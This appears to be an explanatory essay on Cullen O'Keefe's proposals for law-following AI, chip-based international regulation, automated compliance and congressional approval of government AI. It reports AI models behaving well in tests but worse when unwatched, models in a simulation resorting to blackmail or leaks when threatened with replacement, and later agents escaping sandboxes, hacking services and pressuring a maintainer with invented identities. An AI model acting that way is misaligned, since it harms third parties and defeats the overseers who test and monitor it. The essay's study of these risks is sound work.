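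Some participants at the Cambridge workshop thought that rules adapted from employers' or corporate liability would give private companies adequate incentives. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies insure themselves against claims, so liability will make them more careful only if insurers can price the risk accurately or get their clients to reduce it. Insurance against cyberattacks seems to have done little to improve security. But few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones, so the case for law-following AI is stronger in government.

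### Enforcement, and which laws to enforce

O'Keefe and colleagues consider duties for anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. Some of their enforcement tools work after the fact. Courts could treat the use of a henchman as negligence in itself and award punitive damages against a developer that recklessly failed to make its agent law-following. Regulators could impose fines even if the lawbreaking harmed nobody. Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its henchmen. Anyone a henchman had drawn into a bad contract could cancel it.

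For the most dangerous uses, *Law-Following AI* proposes requiring approval before deployment. An agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following, especially before taking a government role in which lawlessness could threaten life or liberty. The paper leaves open whether private companies should need approval too, because a strict system could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. A lighter rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. The paper also suggests chips that would run only certified agents, drawing on the 2024 paper on computing power.

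O'Keefe and his co-authors do not expect agents to obey every law. They give priority to the core of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and they think an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may turn out to be illegal. In unclear cases, the agent could predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignored its own ability to bribe the judge. Predicting rulings would not help with the many rules on the executive branch that never reach a court. It would also give judges great power if a single ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the country, so they suggest using panels of judges chosen at random.

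Readers of the 2022 posts had raised some of these difficulties. One imagined an AI building structures in space that followed modern fire codes to the letter, and complained that some laws are tolerable only because the police rarely enforce them. O'Keefe replied that he had never meant that AI should follow all laws, and that the objection would succeed only if hardly any laws were worth following. His reply deals with the fire codes, but someone still has to choose which laws AI should follow, a hard task that the 2025 article did not address in detail.

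Another reader objected to O'Keefe's suggested design, in which the system would weigh legal risk heavily against its other goals. The reader expected a powerful system to find ways around any such penalty, and argued that it should instead never consider illegal actions, just as a chess program never considers illegal moves. The article moves in this direction by treating the law as a limit on loyalty, although it still allows some legal risk.

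Refusing too much would also cause harm. The workshop proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers allied soldiers. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crimes than women, and refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman.

### Can software intend a crime?

Many laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI systems have no intentions. O'Keefe and his colleagues reply that courts cannot see into human minds either, so they infer intent from the evidence. For an agent, the evidence could include its instructions, its training and the reasoning that many models write out before acting. O'Keefe and his colleagues admit that this written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

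Their fallback is to drop the mental element. A parallel offence for agents could apply when an agent made a false statement to obtain property and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. This is probably their best answer, because the aim is to prevent fraud, which doesn't require deciding whether the software deserves blame. But legislatures would have to rewrite many offences.

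In a poll at the workshop, participants split evenly on whether a human's mental state is a real inner fact or whatever best explains the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the second view, though many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all.

The idea of duties without rights drew criticism from both sides. Some participants feared that it would distract attention from the companies that build agents. Others thought that a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer, a right of appeal and legal defences. The proceedings state that this "seems correct", but that agents would probably still need far fewer rights than people have. A more radical group wanted agents to own property, so that even those with goals of their own would have something to gain from trading with humans.

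### Would agents only pretend to comply?

Hernandez Delgado (2025) gives the most detailed critique in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. She considers the legal half of the proposal quite feasible, because Spain and Britain already have similar entities. A Spanish investment fund is not a legal person, yet it has its own tax number and assets, and courts and regulators can hold it liable in its own name. An AI agent could likewise have money set aside to pay its fines.

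Her doubts are about the technology. O'Keefe and his co-authors concede in their Fordham article that current alignment methods offer no strong guarantee, and she finds no technical reason in it to think that aligning AI with law is easier than aligning it with moral values. An agent might learn to appear lawful during tests and behave differently once supervision weakens. She cites a study of 25 models in which five were more likely to produce harmful output when they inferred that they were deployed than when they inferred that they were being evaluated. This is a serious problem for approval before deployment, the tool that O'Keefe and his co-authors most want to use in government.

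Tests of whether AI models obey rules have given mixed results. Researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for help violating the laws of war, for instance by targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. These are good results on the central question of whether a model will refuse an illegal request, but the requests were blatant and gave the models no reason to comply beyond the request itself.

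Anthropic's researchers put 16 models in simulated companies and gave them harmless goals, then threatened to replace them or gave the company conflicting aims. Models from every developer resorted to harmful behaviour, such as blackmail or leaking secrets, in at least some cases. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not end it. The results show that a model can recognise a rule and still break it, but they are weak evidence of how often current agents would break the law, because the scenarios were artificial and the models are now old.

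A 2026 experiment by the startup Emergence AI offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The company left ten agents in a virtual town for two weeks, told them not to commit crimes, and repeated the simulation with several families of models. According to Malwarebytes' *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026), most of them committed crimes anyway, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did worst. The crimes were simulated, and because no user had ordered them, the experiment tested whether agents obey a prohibition when left alone rather than whether they refuse illegal orders.

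An agent could also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. A reader of the 2022 posts gave the example of voters who expect to lose a referendum and legally stay home, so that turnout falls below the required minimum and the vote is void. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent following the spirit of the law would have to judge the law's purpose, which brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and his co-authors hoped to avoid. The objection is weaker for murder or fraud, where wording and purpose rarely diverge, than for tax or financial regulation.

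Her remedy is repeated testing. A benchmark for legal compliance should include long conversations, attempts to trick the agent and situations in which it seems unsupervised, and it should count refusals of lawful requests as errors. Regulators would repeat the test whenever an agent gained new tools or more autonomy. They would also monitor the agent in use and be able to withdraw its access to computing power, much as Britain's financial regulator can suspend an investment fund it has already approved.

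## Regulation and government use of AI, 2024 to 2026: the newsletter and the later proposals

The repeated testing that Hernandez Delgado recommends is based on the assumption that examining an AI system can show how safe it is. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that this assumption is often mistaken. In their essay, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center presented in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the model. For instance, a phishing email can read exactly like an ordinary message from a bank.

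O'Keefe answered in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, published in his newsletter, Jural Networks. He accepted several of their points and called others incorrect. His conclusion, which he described as "boring", was that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the software around it or the setting where people use it. He thought developers need skill to choose between them, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind were unhelpful.

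The dispute matters for regulation because the pre-release tests that he and his co-authors proposed in 2023 are tests of models. Focusing on the model makes most sense when a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone can then run a private copy and the developer can no longer filter requests or close accounts. But users can retrain an open model until it stops refusing requests, so even then a safeguard inside the model may not last.

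Two weeks later, O'Keefe responded to a common argument for open release, that everyone should have a technology if it helps defenders more than attackers. His response was titled "Widespread access to defense-dominant technologies can still increase risk."

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose hackers succeed 100 times a year. If everyone gets a new security tool, hackers succeed 80 times, so the tool favours defence. If only defenders get it, hackers succeed 50 times. Wide access is then better than no access but worse than restricted access. At first, wide access can even be worse than no access, because attackers may use the tool on the day it comes out, while a hospital takes months to install the fixes. Restricting access is difficult because someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and small organisations with weak security are the most likely to be left out.

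### Chips for Peace

In July 2024, three months after leaving OpenAI, O'Keefe published *Chips for Peace*, a plan for international AI regulation. The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations, which helped lead to international rules on nuclear energy. O'Keefe wanted the United States and its democratic allies to use their control of AI chips to establish similar rules for frontier AI.

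Each member would require frontier AI on its territory to meet common safety standards aimed only at preventing global catastrophes. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing. If tests showed that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, the agreement would leave its regulation to national law.

Members that gained most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with poorer countries. They could offer cash, computing capacity, cheap access to models or help adapting them to local needs. The Windfall Clause had a similar aim but relied on companies' promises, whereas this duty would fall on states. O'Keefe considered sharing a moral imperative and thought it would also compensate countries for accepting the restrictions and give them an alternative to Chinese aid.

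Members would also keep high-risk AI away from countries outside the agreement. They would tighten security around model weights and coordinate export controls on chips, which they might extend to cloud computing and the weights. In his newsletter, O'Keefe later suggested a cheap way to detect stolen weights by hiding the key to a cryptocurrency wallet among them and seeing whether anyone takes the money. A foreign intelligence service that wanted only the model could leave the money alone, so an untouched wallet would be weak evidence that the weights hadn't been stolen.

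The agreement relies on access to advanced chips for its enforcement. By O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands could build the lithography machines needed to make them. A central organisation would publish standards, each country would write them into its own law, and inspectors and fellow members would check that it had. A country that failed would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

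O'Keefe listed many of the plan's weaknesses himself. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Nobody knows whether inspectors could verify how a country uses its chips at an acceptable cost. A country could take its share of chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. The plan also works best if private companies build most frontier AI, because governments may not restrain their own projects.

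China is the hardest problem for the agreement. If China builds an independent chip industry, a threat to withhold chips will no longer influence it. O'Keefe accepted that the agreement would be seriously weakened unless China joined, but he left open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

American chip policy has since moved away from a common framework. President Biden's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the tiers, offering better terms to partners such as India and Poland, and doing more to stop smuggling to China. It warned that very tight controls would shut American companies out of large markets, and that lifting most controls outside China would let the smuggling continue. CNAS (2025), a Washington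 think tank, wanted stronger enforcement and secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the think tank American Compass, proposes banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and describes China's own chips as at least a generation behind.

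Most of the argument over selling advanced chips to China is about markets, smuggling and America's lead. O'Keefe wanted to trade access to chips for safety rules. Selling the chips to China for a share of the revenue uses up some of the leverage his plan depends on.

### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

People who agree that AI will need regulation still disagree about when to start. O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier proposed a way to settle this in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, which LawAI published in January 2026. Frazier is a law professor who had interviewed O'Keefe for the podcast *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (2024). In a summary for LawAI (2026), the two say they usually take opposing sides, one favouring significant regulation and the other a more hands-off approach for now.

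O'Keefe and Frazier start from Professor Paul Ohm's prediction that AI will drive the cost of complying with regulation close to zero. Much compliance work is information processing. The EU AI Act, for example, requires companies to document a system's design, summarise its training data and write instructions for users, and language models already do such work well. O'Keefe had written in March 2025 that law may be one of the most automatable professions. He and Frazier also expect AI to take over some technical work, such as testing other models for dangerous behaviour.

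Some costs would remain. If a rule makes a developer wait several months before releasing a model's weights, AI cannot shorten the wait, and it cannot replace human testers where the law requires them. A company would also lose whatever it could have earned by using its resources elsewhere.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose a bargain. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait, and opponents would agree now to a law that takes effect later. A fixed date would be a poor choice, since nobody knows how fast AI will progress. Their law would instead have an "automatability trigger", coming into force only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In their example, a law against exporting neural networks with certain risky capabilities would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system

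- could tell whether the law covers a given network, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a human reviewer could easily understand.

The price limit keeps the law from favouring large companies over small ones. The human review is more important than it looks, because even an accurate system could flag mostly harmless networks. Suppose companies test 10,000 networks and the law covers ten of them. A system with false positive and false negative rates of 1% would correctly flag about ten networks and wrongly flag about 100, so roughly nine out of ten flags would be wrong. Testing all 10,000 networks would cost up to $100 million.

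O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the example does not require the Secretary to make the finding, so an administration hostile to regulation could delay the law indefinitely. Adding a deadline or an independent decision-maker could fix this.

A deeper problem is their assumption that AI too weak to automate compliance is also less dangerous. They limit this assumption to risks that grow with general ability. But O'Keefe and his co-authors had warned in 2023 that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected. If nobody can build a reliable test for a new danger, the trigger will not be met, however serious the danger. The idea therefore suits costly rules about known risks better than basic duties to report what a model has done.

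### Asking Congress first

In May 2026, O'Keefe's work turned from companies to the government. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) sets out a research agenda on the premise that AI will "come for the federal workforce" under the current president or a later one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, had told the newsletter Executive Functions that AI could massively increase a president's control over the executive branch within three to five years. His abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) adds other ways AI could increase presidential power, including near-perfect automated law enforcement and AI-driven propaganda.

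O'Keefe's own proposal, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), begins with a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which protects it while the case continues. The dispute had intensified debate about which rules should bind the government. Questions included whether it may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons and what a contract permitting "any lawful use" allows. O'Keefe wants Congress to answer many of these questions, but he doubts that it could foresee every choice that goes into a government AI system, and he does not trust the executive branch to make the remaining choices alone.

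His main worry is obedience. Soldiers and civil servants have reason to resist abuses because they have their own values and a duty to uphold the Constitution, and they lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI system built to obey, like the fictional Cyber SEAL Team Six, would have no such reason. It could also operate on a scale that no corrupt official can match, eventually doing the work of entire bureaucracies. The Senate confirms department heads because they hold so much power. O'Keefe reasons that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

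He and his co-authors had already argued that government AI should refuse illegal orders. He now concedes that this is insufficient, because no legal code covers every situation and a clever AI could find and use loopholes without breaking the law. Statutes also cannot capture everything that makes a system trustworthy. AI companies shape their models with documents that combine firm prohibitions with descriptions of good character, which are meant for cases that no rule covers. Congress could hardly define good character in general, but it could judge a particular system, much as senators judge a nominee.

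His example is a system that merges information the government already holds or can lawfully get, including purchased data, public camera footage and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could also use it against political opponents and ignore its allies. The targets would have little protection, since it is very hard for defendants to prove that prosecutors singled them out. An AI agent that follows the law would have little reason to refuse, because each case might rest on a real crime.

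Under the proposal, Congress would list certain government functions as Protected Use Cases and ban AI from them unless Congress had specifically approved the system. O'Keefe suggests including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Many agencies could be exempt altogether. He compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

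Congress would approve two kinds of activity in advance. One is the use of lower-risk systems, perhaps including "narrow" AI built for limited tasks, which is unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. The other is development and testing, because agencies would otherwise have nothing specific to propose. Generous funding would persuade vendors to build prototypes that Congress might reject.

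Once a system was ready, the president would send Congress a report describing the technology, its safeguards and test results. The report would also list the permitted users and purposes, and the changes the agency could make later. Congress could negotiate over any of this. It could set an expiry date, demand regular reports or make the approval void if the agency broke a condition. It might allow security updates while forbidding new and riskier uses.

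Congress would have to approve a system by ordinary law, with the president's signature or over a veto. That law would lift the ban only for the system it described. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe's model here is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated.

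Congress would need experts to judge these reports, and O'Keefe does not want it to rely on the executive branch for that expertise. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), partly modelled on the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress stopped funding. CAIRO would have some shared nonpartisan staff, as well as separate majority and minority staffs so that each party had advisers it trusted. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would have strong protection. Staff with security clearances would examine classified systems, run their own tests and check the quality of tests run by others. Members of Congress could try prototypes at the office.

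O'Keefe recognises that Congress may be too gridlocked for such a task and that its failures could cripple the government's ability to use AI. But he argues that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. As precedent, he notes that early Congresses fixed the number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. He concedes that CAIRO's resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

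The reply works better for the ban than for the approvals. Once the ban exists, a deadlocked Congress leaves it in place, which protects people from abuse but also keeps useful systems out of service. That loss could be large, because developers replace their models often and O'Keefe does not say whether swapping in a new one would count as a permitted change. If a replacement needed a new law, agencies might have to keep using outdated and less secure systems. An agency might also be tempted to run a system for years under the exception for testing.

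Gridlock is a bigger obstacle to passing the ban in the first place. A president who wants obedient AI would have strong reason to veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Criminal penalties have a related weakness, because the president oversees the Justice Department and can pardon offenders. The penalties may deter vendors more than officials, since a company has to consider what the next administration will do. O'Keefe's proposal would therefore be most useful if Congress adopted it before a president came to rely on obedient AI.

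### Rogue agents and "Suspicious Minds"

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe had treated loss of control over AI agents as a possible danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds*, published on November 18, 2026, opens with this attack and others like it. OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents had run commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

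O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. They insist that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise.

One important way to monitor a model is to read its "chain of thought", the steps it writes out while working on a problem. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an overseer who finds a worrying intention there can step in before the model acts. Overseers lose that safeguard if a model reasons in a form that people cannot read, and courts would also lose some of the evidence of intent that law-following AI relies on.

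It would also help the people behind the agent, because a developer could call an attack an unforeseeable accident and nobody could check whether the agent had been pursuing a goal that its training encouraged. Fortune (2026) reported that no one was sure who was responsible for that summer's incidents, and quoted the AI researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering". In one case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer noticed and refused.

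There is a case for holding companies responsible without reading an agent's reasoning. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argued that the law should treat a harmful language model like a defective product and make those who design, implement and use it bear the costs. A court would then need to know what the model did and whom it hurt, but not what it intended. This would address much of the worry about compensation, but it would do less to stop an attack in progress, and a victim would still need records to show which agent was responsible.

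LawAI's public demands after the summer's incidents were mostly about such records. At an event in August, Mackenzie Arnold, who leads its US policy work, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and he wanted these in place before the next major incident.
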